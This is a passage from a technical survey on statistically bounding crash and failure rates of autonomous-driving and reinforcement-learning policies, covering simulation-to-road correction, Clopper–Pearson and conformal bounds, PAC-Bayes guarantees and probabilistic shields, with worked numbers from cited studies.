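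Feng and colleagues also trained eight neighbouring vehicles purely to cause crashes, rewarding them for each one. In one case, three surrounded the car. Engineers can learn from such a crash, but without a weight they cannot tell how often it would happen. O'Kelly and colleagues object to pure searching because developers need likelihoods to decide which faults to fix first. A search that finds nothing is equally hard to interpret, because the search may have been poor.

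Searching is still worthwhile, partly because it can reveal a crash type that importance sampling would otherwise miss. Recent work aims to search more broadly with fewer resources. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses many runs of a stand-in that is easier to run to predict where the real system will fail. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles, because existing methods often produce crashes that don't look like real ones.

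### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfect estimate from any of these methods gives only the crash rate in the simulator. Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and cross-entropy testing typically need a validated model. Liu and colleagues identify two main sources of error, the simulated sensor data and the behaviour of simulated people. They avoided the first by giving Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so their crash rate excludes crashes that start with a perception error.

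The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real Michigan rate of 3.00, but the team had tuned the simulator to match crash statistics. Each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles, and the team repeatedly rescaled the probabilities of these errors until the mix of crash types looked realistic. The match therefore shows that the tuning worked, but provides little evidence about how people would react to an automated car that brakes or hesitates in unfamiliar ways.

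A more direct check compares the same policy on the road and in simulation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the road rate to the simulated rate runs from about 0.9 to 2.6, so the simulator could slightly overstate the near-miss rate or understate it by more than half. The interval is this wide even for events that happen about once in 30 road scenarios. For a crash with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per scenario, observing 17 on the road would take about 17 million scenarios.

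Simulators may not even agree with one another. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a crude simulator with a detailed one to find failures, and treats knowing how often the two agree as a prerequisite for the approach.

### Correcting a simulator with real runs

A biased simulator can still be useful if its errors can be measured. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, pair n real drives with simulated versions of the same drives and add k drives that are only simulated. If F is the result of a real drive and G that of a simulated one, their estimate of the real average is

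(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ.

The second term is the simulator's answer, scaled by β, and the first corrects it by the average difference in the paired drives. The estimate is right on average for any fixed β, however poor the simulator is. With the best β, its variance is

(1/n) (1 − ρ² k/(k+n)) Var(F),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If ρ is 0.9 and simulated drives are plentiful, the variance falls to 19% of its usual value, so the tester needs about a fifth as many real drives.

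*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar correction to robots that handle objects, with confidence intervals that hold for any number of trials. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but simulation brought no benefit when the gap between simulator and reality was too large.

A saving of this size is far too small for rare crashes. Suppose a simulator misses 10% of real crashes and adds the same number of false ones, so ρ is about 0.9. Estimating p = 10⁻⁶ to within 10% would then take 19 million real drives instead of 100 million. Even if 10,000 paired drives contain no crash, by the rule of three the simulator could still miss up to three crashes per 10,000 drives, and running more simulated drives cannot lower that bound. Luo and colleagues say that measuring such extremes is important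 but not the aim of their method.

A large robotaxi company has an advantage because it can replay its own road miles in simulation and get millions of pairs at little cost. But those pairs come from the software that drove the miles. If a new policy brakes earlier or picks another lane, the recording no longer shows how the other drivers would have responded, so the simulator has to generate their behaviour.

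### Simulators learned from video

World models are simulators that learn from recordings to predict what a car's cameras will see next, given the car's actions. Goff and colleagues describe training Comma.ai's driving policy inside one. World models can provide the realistic images that an end-to-end network needs, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding Nvidia's Cosmos to their test for this purpose. Scenes are also quicker to set up, because a tester can start from a text description or a photo instead of building every object by hand.

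Badithela and colleagues warn that these models still hallucinate and that reproducing real-world dynamics accurately remains a major challenge. Occasional errors may not matter much when testing average performance, but they can when estimating rare crashes. If a pedestrian wrongly appears in or vanishes from the generated video once in 100,000 runs, that error alone could affect the estimate more than a true crash probability of 10⁻⁶ does.

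World models are also hard to combine with importance sampling, which needs the probability of each manoeuvre in both ordinary and altered traffic. A simulator with explicit driver models provides these probabilities, but one that generates video may not. Rare events are also a problem because a world model learns how often things happen from recordings that contain very few serious crashes. Liu and colleagues could tune their simulated drivers to match years of police data, but a video model has no setting for how often drivers overlook another car.

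## Failure bounds computed from a limited number of test runs

A tester can run the policy n times under ordinary conditions, count the failures and calculate a bound from the count, without altered traffic or its weights. The formula uses only the outcome of each run, so it works equally for a neural network, a hand-written controller or a policy whose code is unavailable. The bounds published for learned policies and robot planners are mostly between 1% and 20% per run, far above the crash rates that matter for cars.

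### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose k of the n runs fail. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, is the highest failure probability that this result doesn't rule out. Formally, it is the largest q for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) qⁱ(1−q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures if every run fails with probability q. With no failures it becomes (1−q)ⁿ, which gives the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% bound is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

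Hoeffding's inequality is a common alternative:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, including rewards and costs, whereas Clopper–Pearson only handles pass-or-fail outcomes. But Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for the most variable quantity possible, one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Rare failures vary much less, so the margin is far too wide for them.

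| Failures in 10,000 runs | Clopper–Pearson, 95% | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

The Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds nearly agree when a tenth of the runs fail, but differ by a factor of 41 when none do. This factor grows with the number of runs because Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√n. To bound the failure probability at 10⁻⁸ when no runs fail, Clopper–Pearson needs 300 million runs and Hoeffding needs 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

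In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Joseph Vincent, Aaron Feldman and Mac Schwager note that no method can improve on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound unless it adds its own randomness. A clearly tighter bound from the same counts therefore depends on an added assumption, such as a prior belief about the policy.

### Choosing the best of many policies

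Developers rarely test just one policy. Suppose a company trains 100 versions, tests each in 10,000 runs and releases one that had no failures. If every version has a true failure probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴, each has a 4.5% chance of completing its runs without a failure, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will do so. The company would then report an upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for that version, which is lower than its true failure probability.

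The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error δ by the number of candidates. Each of the 100 bounds then uses δ = 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the bound from 10,000 clean runs rises to 7.6 × 10⁻⁴. The increase is fairly small because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even with a million candidates, it would be 1.7 × 10⁻³.

It usually takes fewer runs to choose a policy using one set of runs and then test it in new ones. If the chosen policy completes another 10,000 runs without a failure, the bound returns to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Reaching the same bound by dividing δ among the 100 policies takes about 25,000 runs for each policy. But if the chosen policy fails the new test and the company retrains until some version passes, the company is again choosing among candidates and has to divide δ among the attempts.

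Vincent and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated robot hand that turns an egg of uncertain density and friction. They tested 20 plans in 30 runs each and picked the plan with the lowest bound on its cost. Each bound was meant to hold 80% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen plan's bound held less than 80% of the time when uncorrected, but met the target when corrected. In the worst case, all 20 plans are equally good, so the chosen bound holds only if all 20 do, and the confidence drops from 80% to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

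### Bounds on cost

Besides failure probability, Vincent and colleagues bound three measures of a run's cost, which might combine delay, discomfort and near misses. One is value at risk, the cost that only a fraction α of runs exceed. The tester bounds it by sorting the observed costs and picking one high enough in the list to give the desired confidence. With 100 runs, α = 0.3 and 80% confidence, the bound is the 75th lowest cost. At 95% confidence, the same method needs about 3 million runs to bound the cost that only one run in a million exceeds.

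The other two are the expected cost and CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. Bounding either one requires a known maximum cost, because a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could otherwise raise the average by any amount. The formula assigns the maximum cost to a fraction √(ln(1/δ)/2n) of all runs. For 100 runs at 80% confidence, that fraction is 9%. At 95% confidence, if α is one in a million, the CVaR bound stays at the maximum cost until the tester has made 1.5 × 10¹² runs, so the bound is useless for rare crashes.

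Vincent and colleagues tested all four bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using 100 runs per bound and repeating each calculation 1,000 times. They did not test driving. The bounds held at least as often as their stated confidence level required. But 100 runs are too few to establish a low failure probability, because even if none of them fails, the upper bound on that probability is 1.6% at 80% confidence.

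The bounds also assume that the simulator matches reality exactly. If it doesn't, the tester has to add an allowance for the gap to the bound. Vincent and colleagues tried allowances of up to 0.15, which would be far too large for a car.

### Accepting a policy from a supplier

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns the Clopper–Pearson bound into an acceptance test for a client that can query a policy but can't look inside it. A run fails if the policy doesn't complete its task or if it exceeds a safety budget, which limits the total penalty for events such as entering a hazard. Both conditions matter because a policy that gives up immediately would pass a test of safety alone.

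The tests covered 12 policies, trained with four RL algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, with 10,000 runs of each policy per noise setting. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is at most 5%, with 90% confidence that the bounds for all nine noise settings hold together. Without added noise, two of the 12 passed, with bounds of 1.0% and 3.3%. Both came from the same algorithm, which uses a multiplier to limit expected cost during training.

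A third policy from the same algorithm, driving a simple simulated car, failed in 4.6% of runs. Its bound was 5.1%, just above the 5% limit, so it was rejected. Without the correction for nine settings, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed. A policy this close to the limit needs many test runs. According to GS and colleagues, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

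Sensor noise raised the failure rate far more than action noise did. One of the two successful policies, which steers a robot to a goal past hazards, failed in 2.9% of runs without noise. It failed in 3.0% of runs with random errors scaled to 10% of the range of its actions, but in 39% with errors scaled to 5% of the range of its sensor readings. A certificate for the noise-free simulator would therefore have provided very little evidence about the safety of a robot with slightly worse sensors.

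The result also depends heavily on the safety budget. The other successful policy, for a four-legged robot, had an average failure bound of 3.2% across nine settings with small disturbances. Reducing the budget from 100 to 25 raised the same policy's bound to 80%. The training algorithm had aimed for an average cost of 25, but a policy that meets that average can still exceed 25 in most runs.

GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality for rewards, but the allowed range of rewards was so wide that even 10,000 runs left a margin of 300. This matters little for the four-legged robot, whose average reward was 2,881 and lower bound was 2,581. But the goal-seeking robot averaged only 21.7, so its lower bound of −278 gives almost no information.

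### Testing each plan during the drive

A car can also run such tests while driving. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, do this for a simulated racing car on a track with unknown friction. The software considers both ordinary plans and plans that would provide more information about the friction. Every plan ends with a slow drive along the centre line. The software simulates a plan 1,000 times with different friction values and disturbances, calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound on its probability of failure, and accepts the plan if the bound is at most 5%.

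The software can test up to 64 plans each time it replans, so it divides an overall δ of 0.05 by 64. A plan with no failures in 1,000 runs gets a failure bound of 0.7%, and one with 22 failures gets 4.1% and still passes. An optimiser generates these plans, but the same test would work for plans that a neural network proposes.

In a trial on a slippery track, the car accepted the plan that had failed in 22 simulated runs and then exceeded the limit on its tyre forces. With a stricter tolerance of 1%, it chose another plan and had no violation in eight seconds. Naveed and colleagues consider the violation in the first case consistent with a 5% tolerance. However, the simulated runs drew friction values uniformly from 0.45 to 0.58, and the true value was 0.45, the most slippery in that range. If most of the 22 failures came from the slippery end, the plan's failure probability on this track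 was probably much higher than 4%. The test averages over the friction values the car considers possible, but a given track has the same friction on every run.

The guarantee also covers only one round of planning, and Naveed and colleagues make no claim about a whole lap. If a car carried out 60 plans in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of a violation, it would complete all of them without a violation only about 5% of the time.

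### Bounds from the training data

The methods described so far need new runs after training. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) calculates a bound from the training environments instead. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which refers to δ and ε in that order. A policy normally performs better in training than in new environments, so the PAC-Bayes method adds a penalty that depends on how much the policy changed to fit the data.

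The method works with a probability distribution over policies. The designer fixes a prior distribution P₀ before seeing any data, and training turns it into another distribution, P. For each new environment, the robot draws a policy at random from P. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and there are N training environments, then with probability at least 1−δ

expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

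KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved from the prior P₀. The training algorithm minimises the whole right-hand side, so it moves P away from P₀ only when doing so reduces the training cost by more than it increases the penalty. The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, but a poor prior makes it loose.

If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the bound applies to the collision probability. Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated ground robot to avoid obstacles in 1,000 environments and guaranteed that it would get through at least 87.9% of new ones without a collision. The guaranteed rate for a small drone was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. Those flights alone are weak evidence, since two failures in 20 give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 28% on the failure probability at 95% confidence.

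Majumdar and colleagues get better results from a tighter form of the formula, but the bound still has a minimum. With 1,000 environments, no training collisions and no movement away from the prior, the 95% bound is 0.7%, compared with 0.3% from 1,000 new test runs without a failure. The penalty for moving away from the prior is much larger for large networks. If each of a million weights has its own normal distribution, and training shifts each mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 5,000. With 1,000 environments, the bound on the collision probability is then 99%, even if the robot never collided in training.

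PAC-Bayes is most useful when environments are scarce and the designer wants to train on all of them. If a simulator can easily generate new scenarios, testing the finished policy on fresh ones gives a better bound. The PAC-Bayes bound applies to policies drawn at random from P, but a car company would normally install the same network in every car.

### Sampled barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function of the state that defines a region the designer considers safe. The function is at least 0 inside this region, and a policy that starts there stays there. Engineers traditionally prove this from the equations of motion. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, instead estimate the region from sampled runs, without the equations.

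One method first trains a network to compress images of the robot's surroundings into a few numbers, and defines the barrier function B as a linear function of them. It then uses 1,000 runs to fit a strict barrier and a more generous one. A theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for problems with randomly sampled constraints, limits how often a new run can break the safety rules. The limit depends on the number of runs, the number of violations and the number of parameters in B. The number of parameters matters because a more flexible boundary can fit the sample by luck.

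Safety is unclear for the states between the two barriers, so Prashant and Easwaran continue training from those states. This narrowed the estimated range for the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18% for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% for a cart balancing a pole. They used an error level of 0.001, much stricter than in most of these studies.

Even so, the upper ends of 18% and 15% may be too optimistic. Prashant and Easwaran calculate them with a simplified formula that gives exactly zero for one parameter and no violations, whereas the theorem behind it gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs. They also assume that runs after deployment will resemble those in training. The main benefit of a barrier over a plain count of failures is that it shows where the policy is in trouble, which helps with retraining.

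### Conformal prediction for other road users' paths

Conformal prediction bounds the error of a prediction, such as where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses it to keep a car away from everywhere a pedestrian is likely to be.

The method needs m recorded cases that played no part in training the predictor. For each case, the tester measures the distance between the predicted position and the true one, and sorts these calibration errors from smallest to largest. The radius C is the j-th smallest error, where

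j = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. A circle of radius C around the next prediction will then contain the pedestrian with probability at least 95%. The proof is short. If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds for any predictor, although a bad one produces a large circle.

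If j is larger than m, the list has no such error and the radius is infinite. To avoid this, (m + 1)(1 − δ) can be at most m, which means that

m ≥ 1/δ − 1.

An error level of 5% therefore needs at least 19 cases, and one in a million needs 999,999. The human rate of fatal crashes, converted to a ten-second left turn, is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and an error level that low would need 1.4 billion cases. Even with that much data, the radius would equal the largest error in the collection, so the car might never find a way past a busy pavement.

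The planner of Lindemann and colleagues makes a new plan twice a second. Each plan must keep the car at least a safety distance outside the circle around each pedestrian's predicted position at every future step. For a drive of T steps, the allowed probability that any pedestrian is outside their circle is δ/T at each step, which adds up to at most δ over the drive. If the planner always finds a path that meets these conditions, the car keeps the safety distance from every pedestrian throughout the drive with probability at least 1−δ.

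They tested this in the CARLA simulator at a junction with four pedestrians, using 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.05. The car came too close in one of 100 test runs. From those 100 runs alone, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the failure rate, so counting failures gives about the same bound as the theorem's 5%. The theorem also doesn't quite apply. The drives lasted 60 steps, but they had too little data to divide δ comfortably by 60, so they divided it by 30, which lowers the guarantee for the whole drive from 95% to 90%. They also used the smallest radius found at any time for each prediction horizon, and let the planner relax the distance rule when it could find no other path.

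Under a 95% guarantee, the share of drives that end in a collision could be far below 5%, though the method can't prove how far below. This is because a pedestrian who leaves the circle usually doesn't walk into the car.

### What the 95% averages over

The δ in conformal prediction is the chance that a road user ends up outside the predicted region, so it is closer to ε than to the δ in a complete guarantee. This chance is averaged over both the calibration sample and the new situation. With 19 calibration cases and δ = 0.05, the radius is the largest of the 19 errors, and it has a 13.5% chance of missing more than 10% of future pedestrians. To have 95% confidence that the radius misses at most 5%, the tester needs 59 cases, about three times as many, which is consistent with the rule of three. Vincent and colleagues point out that applying conformal prediction in this stricter way to pass/fail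 runs reproduces the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The guarantee averages over situations, which is a bigger problem for driving. Suppose 4% of the pedestrians at a junction are running children, and the circles miss every one of them but only 1% of everyone else. The overall error is just under 5%, so a guarantee of at most 5% error holds, but it is worthless for the children. A tester could calibrate separately for children, but this requires enough recordings of them and a car that recognises them reliably.

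Conformal prediction also requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old cases and the new one wouldn't change their joint probability. The car's actions can break this. If the recordings come from cars that slowed down early, most of the pedestrians will have kept walking. A planner that relies on its prediction circles may drive closer, making people stop, hurry or step back in ways the recordings don't contain. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't affect anyone's path, which they consider approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. Their experiment couldn't test this assumption because it used pedestrian paths recorded in advance.

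Collecting new recordings with the new planner doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new circles change the planner again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this loop by updating the policy in rounds and using a more robust form of conformal prediction. As with other robust methods, the guarantee depends on a limit to how far people's behaviour can shift.

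Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the region during the drive. After each step it updates the working error level,

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last region missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers δₜ and makes the next region larger, and a series of hits slowly shrinks it. In the long run the share of misses approaches δ, even if people's behaviour changes. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to block risky actions when a robot can't observe everything around it, and *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents two more planners that use conformal prediction among moving obstacles.

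The adaptive guarantee holds only on average over time, so the errors it allows can fall at the most dangerous moments. A car that predicts perfectly for 57 seconds of every minute but wrongly for the three seconds in which a pedestrian crosses still has an error rate of 5%. The region also grows only after a miss, and the first miss may cause a collision.

### The bounds reached and the rates demanded

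The table compares the best relevant figure from each study with some of the rates required of cars. The required rates are for a ten-second drive at 25 mph, except the one for the left turn. Runs in the studies differ in length, and many of the failures are much milder than a crash, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Source of the figure | Evidence | Failure | Bound or target per run |
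|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | 100 runs, 80% confidence | Robot breaks a set limit | 1.6 × 10⁻² if no run fails |
| GS and colleagues | 10,000 runs per setting, 90% | Task not completed or safety budget exceeded | 1.0 × 10⁻² |
| Naveed and colleagues | 1,000 runs per plan, 95% | Racing plan breaks a limit | 7 × 10⁻³ if no run fails |
| Majumdar and colleagues | 1,000 training environments | Collision with an obstacle | 1.1 × 10⁻¹ |
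| Prashant and Easwaran | 1,000 runs, 99.9% | Safety rule broken | 1.5 × 10⁻¹ |
| Lindemann and colleagues | 1,500 calibration runs | Too close to a pedestrian | 5 × 10⁻² |
| Left-turn study by Bouton and colleagues | Target | Any collision | 10⁻⁴ |
| Human drivers in Waymo's cities | Target | Police-reported crash | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Human drivers in the US | Target | Fatal crash | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| EU footnote | Target | Death | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

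The lowest bound, 0.7%, is 70 times the left-turn target and about 25,000 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. Part of this gap comes from the small number of runs, and fast simulators now make it easy to run more. Lowering the bound to the human rate of police-reported crashes at 95% confidence takes about 11 million ten-second runs, or 740,000 miles, without a failure. At the price of training in the self-play simulator Gigaflow, these runs would cost about $6. Lowering the bound to the rate of fatal crashes would cost less than $2,500.

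However, the resulting bound would apply only to Gigaflow's traffic, and the policy trained there did much worse in a simulator built on recorded human driving.

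## Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a component that checks each action the policy proposes against a model of the surroundings, and blocks or replaces any action that is too risky according to the model. It can make the policy fail less often, whereas test runs only measure how often it fails. The guarantee comes from the shield and the model, so nobody has to analyse the neural network. Some shields enforce absolute rules, but a rule against any chance of a collision can leave a car in traffic with no permitted action. Probabilistic shields therefore accept a small probability of failure.

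These shields rely on probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms that calculate the probability that a Markov decision process (MDP) meets a precisely stated requirement. The calculation covers every sequence of events in the model, including those that would occur once in a billion simulation runs.

### Finding the actions that can still end well

Bouton and colleagues state their requirement in linear temporal logic, a notation for claims about how events unfold over time. Its operators include G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". For the left turn the requirement is

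¬collision U goal,

or "no collision until the car reaches the goal", a point 20 metres beyond the junction. The car has to get there eventually, so waiting forever doesn't count as success. The threshold λ for the probability of success is 0.9999.

The next step is to calculate P(s, a), the highest achievable probability of success if the car takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. An algorithm called value iteration sets P to 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then repeats the update

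P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

until the values stop changing. The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the car's next action a′. Each round carries the values one step further back from the goal. A collision ends the run, so its value stays at 0.

Suppose that accelerating leads 99 times in 100 to a state where the car can certainly complete the turn. Once in 100, a pedestrian steps out, and the best response then succeeds 98% of the time. The value of accelerating is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.9998, just below the threshold, so the shield blocks it. If braking has a value of 1, the shield allows it. In general, the allowed actions in state s are

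Act(s) = {a : P(s, a) > λ}.

Bouton and colleagues then train a policy by Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the expected total reward for each action in each state. The car may choose only from Act(s), both when it tries random actions during training and when it drives afterwards. If no action exceeds the threshold, it takes the safest one. The shield limits the risk of collision, so the reward only has to encourage the car to finish quickly.

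### The left-turn experiment

Value iteration needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues divided positions into steps of 2 metres and vehicle speeds into steps of 2 m/s. This gave 204 states for the self-driving car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. Instead of solving this joint problem, they solved one problem with only the other car and one with only the pedestrian, and allowed the actions that passed in both. If no action passed in both, the car braked hard.

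They tested each policy in 10,000 simulated turns with both a car and a pedestrian:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42 |
| RL with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22 |
| Random choice among allowed actions | 0.00% | 87 |
| RL restricted to allowed actions | 0.00% | 28 |

The shield removed all the observed collisions and made the turn about 28% slower than plain RL. Tuning the collision penalty didn't achieve this, and with a penalty of 5, the plain RL policy never left its starting position. When the pedestrian was the only other road user, the shielded policy was both safer and faster than plain RL, taking 17 steps instead of 23. Shielding is a better way to train a policy than adjusting the reward.

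The evidence for the 0.9999 threshold is weaker. With no collisions in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the permitted rate. Confirming the threshold at that confidence level would take about 30,000 runs without a collision, and Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that more simulations might produce collisions.

They rely mainly on the calculation, but they never calculated 0.9999 for the other car and the pedestrian together. Each separate solution assumes that the self-driving car will make the best escape from one road user, and the two escapes may conflict. The best way to avoid the other car might be to speed up, while avoiding the pedestrian requires braking. Treating the two separately also ignores how they interact, since the other car's simulated driver yields to the pedestrian.

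The grid adds another error because real positions fall between grid points, so the shield has to interpolate between the calculated values. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate, but they don't estimate the error. If it is larger than 0.0001, the interpolated values are too inaccurate to determine whether an action meets a threshold of 0.9999.

Even a confirmed collision rate of one in 10,000 turns would be roughly 350 times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in Waymo's cities over ten seconds of driving. Left turns are riskier than average driving, and drivers don't report every minor collision to the police, but these two differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 350.

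### When allowed risks add up

The value P(s, a) is calculated as if the car will act as safely as possible after action a. But the learned policy can take another risky action at the next step, as long as that action's value also exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the threshold λ is 0.9 and the car makes three decisions in a row. Each time, it can choose a fast action with a 5% chance of a collision or a slow action with none. The fast action has a value of 0.95 every time, because the best continuation is to choose slow actions from then on. The shield therefore allows it all three times, but a policy that always chooses it avoids a collision with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, which is below λ.

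The left-turn requirement has the same gap, though here it is harmless. The shield allows a stationary car to brake at every step, because the car could still complete the turn later. A policy that always brakes therefore uses only allowed actions, but its probability of reaching the goal is zero.

Each allowed action can lower the highest achievable probability of success by at most 1−λ, so the collision probability over T decisions is at most T(1−λ), provided the shield allows at least one action at the start. For 28 decisions at λ = 0.9999, this limit is 0.28%, or 28 times the permitted rate. A developer could restore the original limit by raising λ to about 0.9999964, but the shield would then block more actions.

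In the experiment, the risks don't seem to have added up much. With only the other car to avoid, a policy that chose randomly among the allowed actions took 76 steps on average. The limit T(1−λ) permits about 76 collisions in 10,000 such runs, and there were none. Most allowed actions in this model probably carry almost no risk. But random choice is a mild test, because a policy trained for speed will prefer the allowed actions that save time, and those may be closest to the threshold.

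Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a relative threshold instead. Their δ-shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk available),

where each risk again assumes the safest possible behaviour afterwards. With δ = 0.5, the car may take up to twice the lowest available risk. This always leaves at least one action, even when every option is dangerous. But it sets no limit on the total, because if the safest action has a 10% risk, the shield also allows one with 20%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the requirement with high probability. A stricter shield could assume the worst possible behaviour after each action, which would make the limit hold for any policy, but it might leave the car with no allowed action.

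The shield also looks only ten steps ahead, to keep the calculation manageable. In the video game Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% on a small board with one ghost. On the largest board, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield, since ten steps were too few to avoid being surrounded. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, the shield would look only one second ahead, but stopping from 25 mph takes almost two seconds of hard braking.

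More recent shields still make this compromise. To keep the calculation manageable, the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores the risk the system has already taken, so the system may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds.

### A limit on what shields can do

An ideal shield would keep the failure probability below the limit for every policy and never interfere with a policy that already meets the limit. Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that this is impossible in general. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both.

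Their example, in driving terms, is a car that meets either a truck or a tractor around a bend, each half the time. The car can follow safely or overtake, which always causes a crash. The limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A policy that overtakes only trucks or only tractors meets this limit, but one that overtakes both always crashes.

Suppose the car has met a truck and starts to overtake. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done behind a tractor. If it blocks the manoeuvre, it interferes with the policy that overtakes only trucks, which was within the limit. If it allows the manoeuvre, it must stop the car from overtaking tractors on other drives, which interferes with the policy that overtakes only tractors.

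Enforcing a nonzero limit on failure probability is difficult because the probability depends on everything that might happen, while a shield observes only what does happen. With a limit of zero this difficulty disappears, because any action that could lead to an unavoidable risk is unacceptable whatever the policy does elsewhere. A developer who has the whole policy could in principle calculate what it would do behind both the truck and the tractor, but this requires analysing the neural network in every situation, which the shield was supposed to make unnecessary.

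### Risk budgets

One way around the theorem is to make the policy commit itself in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state, which works as a budget for the remaining risk. At the start, q equals the overall limit p. With every action, the policy also has to state the budget it will have in each possible next state, and the shield enforces two conditions:

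- the average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q
- no budget is lower than the smallest achievable risk in that state.

A failure state has a risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The average budget never exceeds p, and every failure contributes its full probability to that average. The failure probability is therefore at most p, whichever policy the learner finds.

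In the illustration with three decisions, the budget starts at 0.1. The first fast action uses 0.05, its probability of collision, which leaves 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 if the car does not collide. After the second fast action, about 0.003 remains. A third fast action would need 0.05, so the shield blocks it. The total collision probability is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, within the limit of 10%.

The policy has to divide its budget before it knows what it will meet around the bend. It can set the budget at 1 for trucks and 0 for tractors, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. This division gives the shield the information that was missing in Heck and colleagues' example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the exact shield earns as much reward as any policy that meets the limit.

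The shield requires the probabilities of every event that affects safety and a reliable upper bound on the smallest achievable risk in each state. Ordinary value iteration starts from an underestimate of the risk of failure, so stopping it early would make the car look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a version that calculates both lower and upper bounds. They tested the shield on small tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded policies stayed within the limits during and after training, but learned more slowly than unshielded ones.

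### Deciding which risks to allow

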